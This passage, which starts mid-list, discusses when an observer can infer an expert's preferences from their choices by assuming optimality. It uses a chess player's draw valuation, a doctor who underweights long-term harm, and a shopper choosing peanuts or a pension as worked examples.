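- the expert has learned from quick, clear feedback in a setting where good choices reliably lead to better results;
- that feedback covered the part of the goal the observer wants to infer;
- the observer knows what the expert knew, which options the expert considered and what each one cost;
- the observer wants to copy or predict the expert, or to pursue the same goal with better means, and doesn't need to find the expert's mistakes.

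A chess master in a tournament comes close to meeting all of them. Suppose that he can play a safe line, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of a draw, or a sharp one, with a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of a draw. He plays safe. If a win is worth 1 to him, a loss 0 and a draw $d$, then

$$0.05 + 0.9d \ge 0.5 + 0.1d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge 0.56.$$

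Suppose a highly rated chess player takes a draw instead of playing a sharp line that gives him slightly better than even chances of winning. A draw is usually worth half a win, so we can infer that he values it a little more than that today, perhaps because it would secure first place. This inference is reasonable because his rating makes it likely that he judged the chances about right, and we know from the rules which moves he had. It would be much weaker if he had ten seconds left on his clock, because he might never have looked at the sharp line.

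Treating doctors as optimal is harder to justify, as their place on both of Shanteau's lists suggests. Suppose treatment A brings 8 points of relief within weeks and 6 points of harm years later, while treatment B brings 5 points of relief and 1 of harm. A doctor keeps choosing A. If she gives later harm a weight of $w$ compared with relief, an observer who treats her as optimal concludes that $8 - 6w \ge 5 - w$, so $w$ is at most 0.6. To that observer, she seems to care rather little about her patients' future.

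But she sees her patients again after six weeks and seldom after six years. If she believes that A does only 2 points of harm, her choice means that $8 - 2w \ge 5 - w$, and $w$ could be as high as 3. Practice has probably made her a good judge of relief, but it has taught her little about later harm. Using Kőszegi and Rabin's method, the observer could offer her a small bet on how many of a colleague's patients will be ill again in six years. They should be a colleague's patients so that she has nothing else at stake. If she expects far fewer than the records show, the observer knows roughly how mistaken she is and can allow for that when inferring her goal. A hospital that wanted only to copy her prescriptions could do so without inferring her goal, but it would copy the harm as well. A hospital that gave later harm the same weight as relief, as she may do herself, would switch to B.

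The shopper has no rating or certification, and her own enjoyment is the only standard. She learns within the hour whether she likes the peanuts she bought, but not whether she would have preferred a packet she didn't notice. After years of buying peanuts, she is probably a good judge of the brands she has tried, so an observer can safely treat her choices among those as showing what she likes. The observer should be much more careful about inferring her preferences from her choice of pension, which she may make only once and not see the results of for thirty years.

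The shopkeeper can easily test whether a customer prefers the expensive peanuts by putting the plain packet at eye level for a week. If she switches to it, she never cared for flashy wrapping. If she picks up both, reads the labels and still buys the expensive one, an observer has a much better reason to think she prefers it.
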